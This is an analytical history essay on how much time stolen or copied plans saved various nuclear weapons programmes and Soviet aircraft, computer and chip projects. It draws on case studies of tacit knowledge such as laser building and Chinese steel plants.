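A committee of six ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build a British bomb. Penney had written a ten-page plan in October 1946, but nobody told him of the decision until May 1947, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Counting from May shortens the project to 5.4 years. The count could also reasonably start in September 1945, when British officials began planning for plutonium production, which gives 7.1 years. The government approved a production reactor before it formally approved a bomb. No one challenged Churchill when he told Parliament in November 1945 that he took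 it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, according to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2022).

Most of that time went into making plutonium. Britain's first reactor started at Harwell in August 1947, and a larger one, which Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* describes as the first, followed in July 1948. Neither could make enough plutonium for a bomb. The first large production reactor, at Windscale on the north-west coast, started in October 1950, and chemists there produced their first plutonium metal in the spring of 1952. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands off Australia.

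Penney's team therefore had about five years to design a bomb before Britain had enough plutonium for one. Los Alamos had designed its plutonium bomb in little more than two years, though with a far larger staff. A British team without any Los Alamos veterans might still have finished in five years, in which case the veterans' knowledge saved Britain effort but little time. Knowledge of the American plutonium plants would probably have helped more, because the plutonium supply determined how soon Britain could have a bomb.

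France tested a bomb on 13 February 1960 in the Algerian Sahara. French scientists had worked on reactors and plutonium chemistry in the wartime Anglo-Canadian project, but none had designed bombs at Los Alamos. They started up a small reactor in December 1948. In December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, authorised secret work on a weapon. In April 1958 a later prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960.

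France thus took slightly less time than Britain from decision to test, with much less knowledge of the American design. But it had a head start, because its engineers were already building a plutonium reactor at Marcoule in 1954. Counting from each country's first reactor, Britain took 5.1 years and France took 11.2. That comparison is unfair to France, which didn't decide to build a bomb until about six years after its first reactor.

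### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China decided to build a bomb in January 1955 and at first had a lot of Soviet help. In October 1957 the Soviet government promised a sample bomb and technical data. Soviet engineers helped design and equip a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium. In 1958 visiting Soviet weapons designers described the structure of an atomic bomb to Chinese officials.

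Relations between China and the Soviet Union then broke down. The Soviet government wrote in June 1959 that it would not send the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its specialists. The Chinese named their project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. They tested their first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the specialists left.

When the specialists left, Chinese scientists already had years of training, an enrichment plant under construction, and a general account of how an atomic bomb worked, so those four years do not measure how long China would have needed without help. Chinese engineers still had to finish the Lanzhou plant and learn to run it during a famine, without the people who had designed its equipment. The plant first produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before the test.

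Not having the sample bomb may therefore have delayed China only a little, since a finished design would have had to wait for uranium. Losing the Soviet engineers probably caused a longer delay, because enrichment was the slow step. How much longer depends on how quickly the Lanzhou plant would have started with their help, and there is no comparable plant to base an estimate on.

### What A. Q. Khan's theft did for Pakistan

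Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to seek a bomb, and his scientists first pursued plutonium. That May a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering firm, according to *A.Q. Khan*, a profile published by GlobalSecurity.org. FDO was a subcontractor to Urenco, a Dutch, German and British consortium that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier form of uranium drifts towards the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands of them.

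After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan offered Bhutto his services and argued for using enriched uranium instead of plutonium. He stayed in the Netherlands for another year to gather information, and returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge blueprints, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Khan's knowledge of Urenco's suppliers also helped. In August 1975, before Khan left, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Pakistan's purchases grew over the next few years, and many were from Dutch firms that Khan knew, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the factory that made them. After moving to Pakistan, he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, sometimes through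 go-betweens (NonPro Archive, *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)*, 2021), so the blueprints alone evidently did not answer all his questions.

Khan later gave the dates of the main steps in a television interview, which Aftergood (2009), in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program*, summarised.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Khan returns to Pakistan | December 1975 | – |
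| First enrichment of uranium | 6 April 1978 | 2 years 4 months |
| Enrichment to 90 percent, enough for a bomb | Early 1983 | Almost 5 years |
| Khan reports a weapon ready to test at a week's notice | 10 December 1984 | Almost 2 years |

These are Khan's own dates, and he had an interest in making his laboratory look fast. A gift from China, separate from the Urenco theft, also helped Pakistan build the 1984 weapon. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) reports Khan's account that a Pakistani military aircraft left western China in 1982 with a bomb blueprint and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs.

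In the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the BBC journalist Gordon Corera, who wrote a book about Khan, says the stolen designs played a central part in the Pakistani programme. How many years they saved depends on what Pakistan would have done without them. Its engineers might have developed their own centrifuge. According to Ord, American, British and Soviet teams all abandoned centrifuges during the Second World War, but small American and Soviet teams made them work afterwards with fairly minor innovations. Pakistan reached first enrichment in two years and four months, so the theft saved under three years if a Pakistani team would have needed five without it, and almost eight if it would have needed ten.

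The other possibility is that Pakistan would have kept to plutonium. In 1978 France backed out of a deal to supply a plant for extracting plutonium, and Pakistan did not start its own plutonium production reactor until 1998. Using 1998 as the baseline would put the saving at more than 13 years, which is surely too high because Pakistan had less reason to hurry with plutonium once it had enriched uranium. A saving of several years seems likely, but the evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

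Khan also sold the designs. Trevor Edwards, who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with international inspectors and recognised centrifuges identical in every dimension to the old Urenco models. Those models were nearly thirty years old by then, so Iran was still about that far behind in centrifuge design despite having Urenco's drawings.

### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

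Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets American research on the hydrogen bomb as well as the plutonium bomb, but most of the hydrogen bomb research concerned a design that could not work. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. The physicist Edward Teller favoured the unworkable design, later called the classical Super, from 1942 to 1950. A fission bomb was meant to heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and start a fusion reaction that would spread along the cylinder.

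*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes two faults that calculations at Los Alamos revealed in Teller's hydrogen bomb design in 1950. Igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium, a rare and still heavier form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs. And even if the deuterium ignited, it would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

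In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that worked. In this design, radiation from a fission bomb squeezes a separate capsule of fusion fuel to a very high density before the fuel burns. The United States tested it in November 1952. Fuchs had left Los Alamos long before the design was found, so he could not have passed it on.

He did pass on some information, mainly on 13 March 1948, when he met the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov in London. According to *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996), a history by a Russian weapons physicist, the papers he handed over described the classical Super in detail, with measurements and graphs. Stalin received a translation in April. Soviet leaders took it as a sign that the Americans might be close to a hydrogen bomb, and in June they ordered a study of one. The order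 created a new group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included the young Andrei Sakharov.

Tamm's group was not allowed to see the intelligence. That autumn, while working through another team's calculations on deuterium, Sakharov thought of a different bomb, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. His colleagues called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, and it was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The stolen design did not work, but Sakharov was working on the problem because of the alarm it had caused.

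Soviet secrecy wasted part of what the spies had obtained. In 1945 Soviet intelligence acquired figures showing how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, three and a half years before anyone published such data. Tamm's group needed these figures in 1949, and Khariton asked Beria to release them. Officials refused to show Tamm the documents but sent him the numbers, without their source, on 27 April. The theft saved his group no time, because an American journal had published similar data twelve days earlier.

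Soviet scientists also kept working on the classical Super, which they called the Tube, until early 1954. They came up with the idea for a two-stage bomb like Teller and Ulam's only then, according to Physics Today (1996). They tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs. Getting from idea to test took about 22 months in the Soviet Union and 20 in the United States, so most of the three-year lag came from having the idea later.

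American physicists argued about the value of Fuchs's information before either the United States or the Soviet Union had tested a two-stage bomb. Hans Bethe wrote in a secret memorandum of May 1952 that a Soviet programme based on it "must have led to the same failure" as the Super, the early American design. Teller replied that the Super and the successful design were more alike than Bethe claimed, because Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked on a way of igniting the Super that already used radiation to compress fuel. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, calls their 1946 proposal the prototype of the Teller-Ulam design. The papers Fuchs gave the Soviets in March 1948 included a version of the proposal.

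Teller was therefore right that the Soviets had received the crucial principle, but Bethe was closer to the truth about its practical value to them. The Soviets left it unused for almost six years, and the Americans, who had Fuchs's proposal in their own files, took five years to see its potential.

Some writers have looked for another source of the Soviet idea. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in *Scientific American*, asks how several Soviet physicists could have arrived at the same time at an idea that Bethe considered a stroke of genius. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet chemists analysed fallout from the 1952 test, which would have shown that the fuel had burned under enormous compression. Bethe told them that the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the debris and build a bomb.

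Soviet documents released since then give this theory little support. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found that even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. A sketch from January 1954 shows a fission bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. This suggests that the designers came up with the idea themselves, using a fission bomb because they wanted to compress the Sloika harder than chemical explosives could. Wellerstein and Geist add that if espionage had helped, the security services would probably have said so by now, since it would have embarrassed Sakharov, who became a dissident.

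It is unclear whether Fuchs's papers sped up or delayed work on the hydrogen bomb. They led to an organised effort sooner, but they also encouraged years of work on the Tube. Since that work ran alongside the Sloika, the loss was probably more in labour than in time.

### The W88 warhead

In the late 1990s American politicians argued over whether China had stolen the design of the W88, a compact hydrogen warhead for submarine missiles. Much of the evidence came from a Chinese document dated 1988, which contained data and drawings of American warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*.

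A committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox alleged in its report of 25 May 1999 that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W88, and had moved from 1950s-style weapons to modern designs in "a handful of years". The United States had needed decades and many tests to make the same progress. The contrast implies an enormous saving of time only if China would otherwise have taken as long as the United States. By the 1990s China had three decades of experience of its own, and in 1967 it had tested a hydrogen bomb only 32 months after its first fission bomb.

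A month earlier, American intelligence agencies had concluded more cautiously that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping it concentrate on promising designs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. China had obtained at least basic design information on several warheads. But it had also learned from publications, conferences and its own research. The agencies could not determine how much each source had contributed, so they did not estimate how many years espionage had saved.

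The Los Angeles Times (1999) read the assessment as suggesting that China had either not seen the value of the secrets or been unable to use them. In April of that year, President Clinton had said China had at most marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years (Congressional Research Service, *China*). A critic of the Cox Report at the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the political uproar had drowned out the agencies' findings. Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (1999) reported that Jay Davis, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, said China would need years of experiments and engineering even with W88 blueprints. Opponents of the administration called his statement a whitewash.

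The Cox committee and Clinton could both be partly right, because the committee was judging when China could design and test a small warhead, while Clinton was describing what it had deployed. According to the damage assessment, China probably wanted smaller warheads so that it could put its missiles on mobile launchers, where they would be harder to destroy. Its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, did not enter service until about 2006. If the warhead was ready well before the missile, stealing the design did little to speed up the deployment of mobile missiles.

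## Why are stolen plans often not enough?

Soviet, British and Pakistani engineers all began with a proven bomb design but still needed years to build a bomb. They spent part of that time producing uranium or plutonium and part learning skills that nobody had written down. Researchers have studied such skills in laser laboratories, weapons programmes and steel plants, and the best measurements of their value come from the steel plants.

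### Copying a laser

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the North American laboratories that had helped them.

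In Harry Collins's 1974 study of laboratories trying to build a type of gas laser called a TEA laser, nobody he interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

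The builders often did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says that people who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold its large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench and connected it with a longer wire, and the extra length stopped the laser from working.

Builders could also aim for more precision than they needed. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that collaboration on this one problem could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

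Some of the missing information was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. A spy with access to the laboratory's notebooks might have found some of what the articles left out. But the experts did not fully understand the laser themselves, so a spy could not have stolen a correct explanation of how it worked from them. One expert had four theories, which contradicted each other.

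Collins studied only a few laboratories, and he chose a new field in which few people had yet learned the necessary skills. He warned that this field probably illustrated his argument unusually well.

### Copying the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) similarly argues that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to go through something like the original invention again.

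Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Many of the new staff worked on practical engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that even the best computer programs could not replace human judgement. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal.

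The Soviets and the British both took slightly longer to copy the American plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, even though the British team included Los Alamos veterans. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 people for atomic research on reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

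But these comparisons with how long the Americans took do not show that the plans saved little time. Measuring the time saved would require an estimate of how long the Soviets and the British would have needed without the American design.

MacKenzie concedes that the first bomb tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that bomb-building skills can pass only from person to person. No one on the Soviet team had worked on the American bomb, yet the team's copy worked the first time. The bomb programmes therefore support the weaker claim that plans leave a copyist with a great deal of work, but a government with enough scientists and money can do it.

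### Organisation and secrecy

Even a programme with the right information and experts can fail if it is badly run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, drew this conclusion from past biological weapons programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She later expanded the article into a book, for which she interviewed former American and Soviet scientists.

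*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book, which describes a Soviet programme where central planning and secrecy led staff to concentrate on correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. In the book's account, the American programme suffered from poor coordination and low priority, and Iraq pushed out professional scientists in favour of loyal members of the ruling party.

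Her point about secrecy also applies to stolen plans, although these programmes are not a direct test of theft. A government that steals plans usually wants to hide the theft even from most of its own scientists, as Soviet officials did with the hydrogen bomb papers.

Even the original owner of a technology can lose the skill to make it. In the early 2000s the United States had trouble reproducing a foam material for its Trident missile warheads, because experienced staff had retired since the Cold War.

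One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objected that the book never defines success. Without a definition, nobody can say how many years poor organisation delayed a programme. He also asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was run so badly. The book attributes this to the Soviet Union's long history of research, which gave it more absorptive capacity. Hymans found this plausible but thought it didn't explain how a mismanaged programme could draw on that history.

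### Soviet steel plants in China

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses a historical accident to measure the value of training separately from that of equipment. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial complexes, including 304 steel plants meant to duplicate 14 Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts were supposed to spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

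Much of this help arrived late or not at all. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed machinery bound for China. There were few experts to send, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants started production with old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither.

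Three of the plants were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou received its furnace and training. Tangshan received its furnace, but the experts had to go home before they could visit. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, which had to keep its old equipment. A researcher who toured the plants in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and producing huge amounts of scrap.

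Giorcelli and Li argue that which plants received help depended on luck rather than on the plants' quality. The three groups had similar output, productivity and staff in the year before the help was due, and their output had followed similar trends for the previous five years. Giorcelli and Li used annual reports from 1949 to 2000 to compare how each plant's output changed after its help arrived or should have arrived. They found no sign that the government later favoured one group with extra materials or loans.

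Machinery alone gave only a temporary advantage. For the first two years, plants that had received only machinery had no statistically significant lead in steel output over plants that had received nothing. Their lead reached 12.0 percent in the seventh year and then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant.

The advantage from training kept growing. Plants with both machinery and training produced 7.9 percent more than plants with only machinery after two years, 19.1 percent more after 20 years and 48.7 percent more after 40. Their productivity advantage grew in almost the same way, so they were not simply using more workers or materials.

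Part of the gain came from better routines. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could find problems while they were still making the steel. The experts also taught preventive maintenance, and the trained plants lost fewer hours to breakdowns.

The training also helped plants move beyond the Soviet technology and encouraged them to set up their own research laboratories. In the 1960s the trained plants were more likely to adopt a new steelmaking process that blew oxygen through molten iron. When the Soviet machinery became obsolete, they were more likely to replace it with modern casting equipment. Plants with only machinery were no more likely to make these changes than plants with neither machinery nor training.

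The Soviet Union provided this help openly, so the results apply to theft only by analogy. The plants that received only machinery were in a position like that of an unusually successful thief, who gets complete, working machines as well as the blueprints. A thief with only documents would first have to build the machines, and would probably do worse.

However, an imitator with more experience would need less training. In 1957 fewer than 35 percent of the technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. The plants also operated in a planned economy under a Western embargo that lasted until at least 1978, so they could not easily buy the missing skills elsewhere. No plant received training without machinery, so the study cannot show what training alone would have achieved.

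The study measures output rather than time saved. Output at the plants that received nothing stayed mostly flat, so a 12 percent lead cannot be converted into years. But the first two years suggest a delay, because the trained plants were already ahead of the untrained ones, which had not yet gained measurably from their new machines.

### Who gains most from stolen knowledge?

The research laboratories at the trained plants illustrate the argument of *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, that a company builds its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge over years of its own research. The paper adds that a company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may later be unable to tell which outside discoveries matter.

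Easy copying therefore does not always discourage research. A company has more reason to employ its own scientists when there is more to learn from its rivals.

The imitators best able to use stolen plans often need them least. A strong laboratory can follow the plans easily but would soon have solved the problem anyway, while a weak one has years of work ahead of it but cannot do much with the plans. Theft may therefore save the most time for imitators in between, as in this invented example.

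| Imitator | Years needed alone | Years needed with stolen plans | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak | 25 | 23 | 2 |

Collins found a case like the one in the first row. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the TEA laser, so stealing the Canadian plans for it could have saved them only about six months. Yet neither seems to have thought of the simpler version that the Canadians had built first, which suggests that even a strong laboratory can gain from an idea it has missed.

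Soviet physicists were skilled, but the stolen bomb plans probably saved them a year or two by giving them a tested implosion design.

### Relearning and hiring

Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme. It makes early failures more common and the programme slower and more expensive. The imitator's engineers can eventually work out the missing skills by trial and error, as the Soviets did.

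Copiers can also hire people who already have the necessary skills. To build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, the American physicist Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. The Soviet Union hired foreign specialists on a much larger scale during its first five-year plan. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* uses records of more than 5,000 North American specialists from a single recruitment drive for the region of Karelia.

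Some skills become unnecessary as manufacturers build them into equipment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", as Dennis puts it. Now a laboratory can buy a PCR machine and train its staff to use it. But buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill. Iraq needed time to learn to run the equipment it bought for its nuclear programme, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy as they have grown more complex.

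The time this relearning takes is harder to establish. Dennis thinks the bomb design Pakistan received from China did little to speed up its programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. But nobody knows how long they would have taken to design their own, so the Chinese design may have saved more time than Dennis suggests.

The length of the delay also depends on how hard the imitator tries. The Soviet bomb project had priority for the country's scientists and money, and its staff learned the missing skills within four years. The Chinese steel plants without Soviet training had no such priority and were still falling further behind the trained plants after 40 years.

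## What did copying do for Soviet aircraft, computers and chips?

Soviet engineers spent decades copying Western machines, often from working examples. Three of the products have dates clear enough to measure the lag: a bomber, a family of computers, and microprocessors (the chips that carry out a computer's instructions).

| Product | Western original | Soviet copy | Lag | Lag for later products |
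|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber | B-29, in service 1944 | Tu-4, in service 1949 | 5 years | About 1 year by 1956 |
| Mainframe computers | IBM System/360, 1965 | First ES computers, 1972 | 7 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Microprocessors | Intel 8080, 1974 | K580, 1978 | 4 years | 6 years for the Intel 8086 |

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings on Soviet territory after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the Pacific war, so it interned the aircraft, and it refused to return them. The United States had twice declined to supply it with B-29s as wartime aid. Soviet crews flew three of the bombers to Moscow. One of them, the "Ramp Tramp", arrived in June 1945, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

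Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 as fast as possible and to stop work on his own comparable bomber, the ANT-64. Tupolev's staff took one B-29 apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third as a reference. They photographed and analysed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to an account quoted in *A Compelling Story from Aviation History* (Bayou Renaissance Man, 2014). At the busiest times, workers had one day off a month. They feared that a colleague would report any departure from the original to the police.

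Soviet factories copying the B-29 could not get aluminium sheet in the American thicknesses, because American mills rolled it to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills used metric sizes. A slightly thicker sheet makes an aircraft heavier, and a thinner one makes it weaker. Tupolev decided not to convert the American measurements because that would have taken too long. His engineers still had to rework many parts to suit the sheet they could get, and they accepted smaller safety margins. Factories also had to learn to make unfamiliar alloys. The prototype was only 340 kilograms heavier than a B-29, a difference of less than one percent.

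The Tu-4 had Soviet engines and heavier guns, but engineers found it hard to change much else, even where a Soviet part was better. They needed a general's permission to use Soviet parachutes.

The copy first flew on 19 May 1947, four years and eight months after the B-29 did. It entered large-scale service in 1949, and the Soviet air force had more than 270 by 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

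Nobody knows when the ANT-64 would have been ready, so the time saved is hard to estimate. Copying probably saved at least a year, because Soviet factories had built only 93 of their wartime heavy bomber, the Pe-8, and any modern successor would also have needed new materials and equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Tu-4 with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers.

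Getting the Tu-4 early did less for Soviet nuclear forces. The aircraft entered service in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, but the Soviet Union did not drop an atomic bomb from one until October 1951. It had fewer bombs than aircraft to carry them, so a later Tu-4 might have delayed the nuclear force very little.

Soviet engineers were still able to design new bombers after copying the B-29. Tupolev's team first tried to develop the copy further with the Tu-85, which was more than 50 percent heavier than the B-29 and had nearly twice its range, but the government cancelled it after two prototypes. Newer Soviet designs then caught up quickly. The American B-47 jet bomber entered service in 1951 and the Soviet Tu-16 in 1954. The longer-range B-52 followed in 1955 and the propeller-driven Tu-95 in 1956.

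### Why the Soviets chose IBM's computers

IBM's System/360 was a family of computers, from small to large, that could all run the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger model without rewriting its software. Soviet ministries had been building computers that could not share programs or equipment. In 1967 the Soviet Union announced a compatible family, and by 1969 it had settled on IBM's design and brought in five East European countries. They called the project the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials. Western analysts usually called the computers Ryad, the Russian for "series".

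A computer that accepts the same instructions as an IBM machine can in principle run programs written for that machine, and IBM and its customers had already written a great many. The design was also a safe choice, because other Western companies had built successful computers based on it, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980).

The developers used nearly every means of collecting information, but they could get much of it lawfully. IBM treated a large part of its software as public. It had also legally exported computers to the Soviet Union, and their owners could join SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. The CIA judged that technical documents, both public and proprietary, helped the developers more than studying IBM's machines did. Theft therefore accounts for only part of whatever time the copying saved.

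The software took much longer to adapt than the developers had hoped. ES computers used different electronic components from IBM's and ran at different speeds, so IBM's lowest-level code, which depends on the circuits, was almost useless on them. Hungarian programmers failed to run an IBM program on the ES-1020, an early model. The East German ES-1040 did run an unmodified IBM operating system, but Western experts estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The commands stayed in English, so some operators needed a dictionary.

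Copying also led Soviet designers to make mistakes. American engineers had published enthusiastic articles about circuit boards with many layers, and the Soviet ES-1050 used boards with 12. By then American designers rarely used more than four layers for similar circuits, because each extra layer made faulty boards more likely. The CIA suspected that the Soviets had missed this change. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

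### Did copying IBM hold Soviet computing back?

Some prominent Soviet computer scientists opposed the decision and wanted to build on Soviet computers such as the BESM-6, which went into production in 1968 and carried out about a million operations a second. The ES-1060, which had the same nominal speed, reached customers only in 1978. The decision drew money and engineers away from the Soviet designs. It also tied the project to IBM's timetable, because the developers could not copy a new machine until IBM had revealed it.

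The lag persisted from the first generation of ES computers to the second, which was based on IBM's System/370. Both reached customers seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Allowing for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the lag.

Defenders of the decision can argue that it gave more people access to computers. Soviet factories made 355 BESM-6 machines over 19 years, while the ES countries together made more than 15,000 compatible mainframes. Those mainframes let users in different ministries and countries share software, which a faster but rarer machine could not have done.

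Soviet designs that did not follow IBM also fell behind. The Elbrus-1, a powerful computer designed in Moscow in the 1970s, was organised much like an American Burroughs machine of 1970, though it was more ambitious. The United States delivered its first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. These projects depended on the same Soviet chips and disk drives as the ES computers, and suffered from the same secrecy between institutes and the same pressure to meet production quotas at the expense of quality.

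Copying IBM probably did make a lag of several years unavoidable, as the critics say. But the record of the Elbrus suggests the Soviet Union would have lagged by about as much with its own designs, and would have had fewer programs to run.

Closer copies gave quicker results. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 were small computers modelled on the PDP-11 from the American company DEC, and they could run DEC's programs without changes. Soviet machines of this class were four to six years behind American ones. But the Soviets could gain on an older type of machine and still fall further behind the newest. DEC introduced a more powerful class, the VAX, in 1978, and by late 1984 the Soviets still had no equivalent.

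### Why a copied chip is already old

An engineer who copies a chip has to obtain a sample, trace its connections, work out what they do, and then find a way to manufacture it. The original manufacturer keeps improving its products in the meantime. If the best chips double in capacity every *d* years, and the copy enters production *c* years after the original, then the leader's newest chip is ahead by a factor of

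2^(c/d)

With a doubling every two years, the gap looks like this.

| Years from original to copy | Leader's advantage when the copy enters production |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 times |
| 6 | 8 times |
| 8 | 16 times |

Copying more chips does not reduce the lag. An imitator that takes six years to copy each chip stays six years behind, even though each of its chips is much better than the last, and it falls further behind if newer chips take longer to copy. It can catch up only by copying faster or by designing its own chips before the leader releases the next ones.

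Soviet copies usually took four to seven years. According to the CIA, the Soviet version of Intel's 8086 microprocessor appeared six years after the original, and a copy of one Motorola design took seven. The Soviets were three to five years behind in memory chips.

The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor. So at least two years of the delay in copying the 8086 came from other steps, for example obtaining a sample or getting the chip into production.

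Soviet factories struggled to produce even simple chips. Soviet engineers first copied a family of Texas Instruments circuits exactly, down to the wiring diagrams, but the chips their factories made were too slow. American manufacturers had solved this problem by adding gold to precisely chosen parts of the chip. Soviet factories lacked the technique, so the engineers added a transistor to the circuit instead.

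Low output also slowed learning, because a factory that makes fewer chips takes longer to find out which steps cause the most defects. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which would mean roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

Buying or smuggling production equipment probably helped more than copying individual chips. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In one early year, it acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces. American officials estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985, and credited this equipment with most of the Soviet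 progress.

Foreign equipment could also give poor results. A Japanese company built a complete factory for one kind of computer memory at Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the company itself stopped making that kind of memory. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because the quality of Soviet metals was too low.

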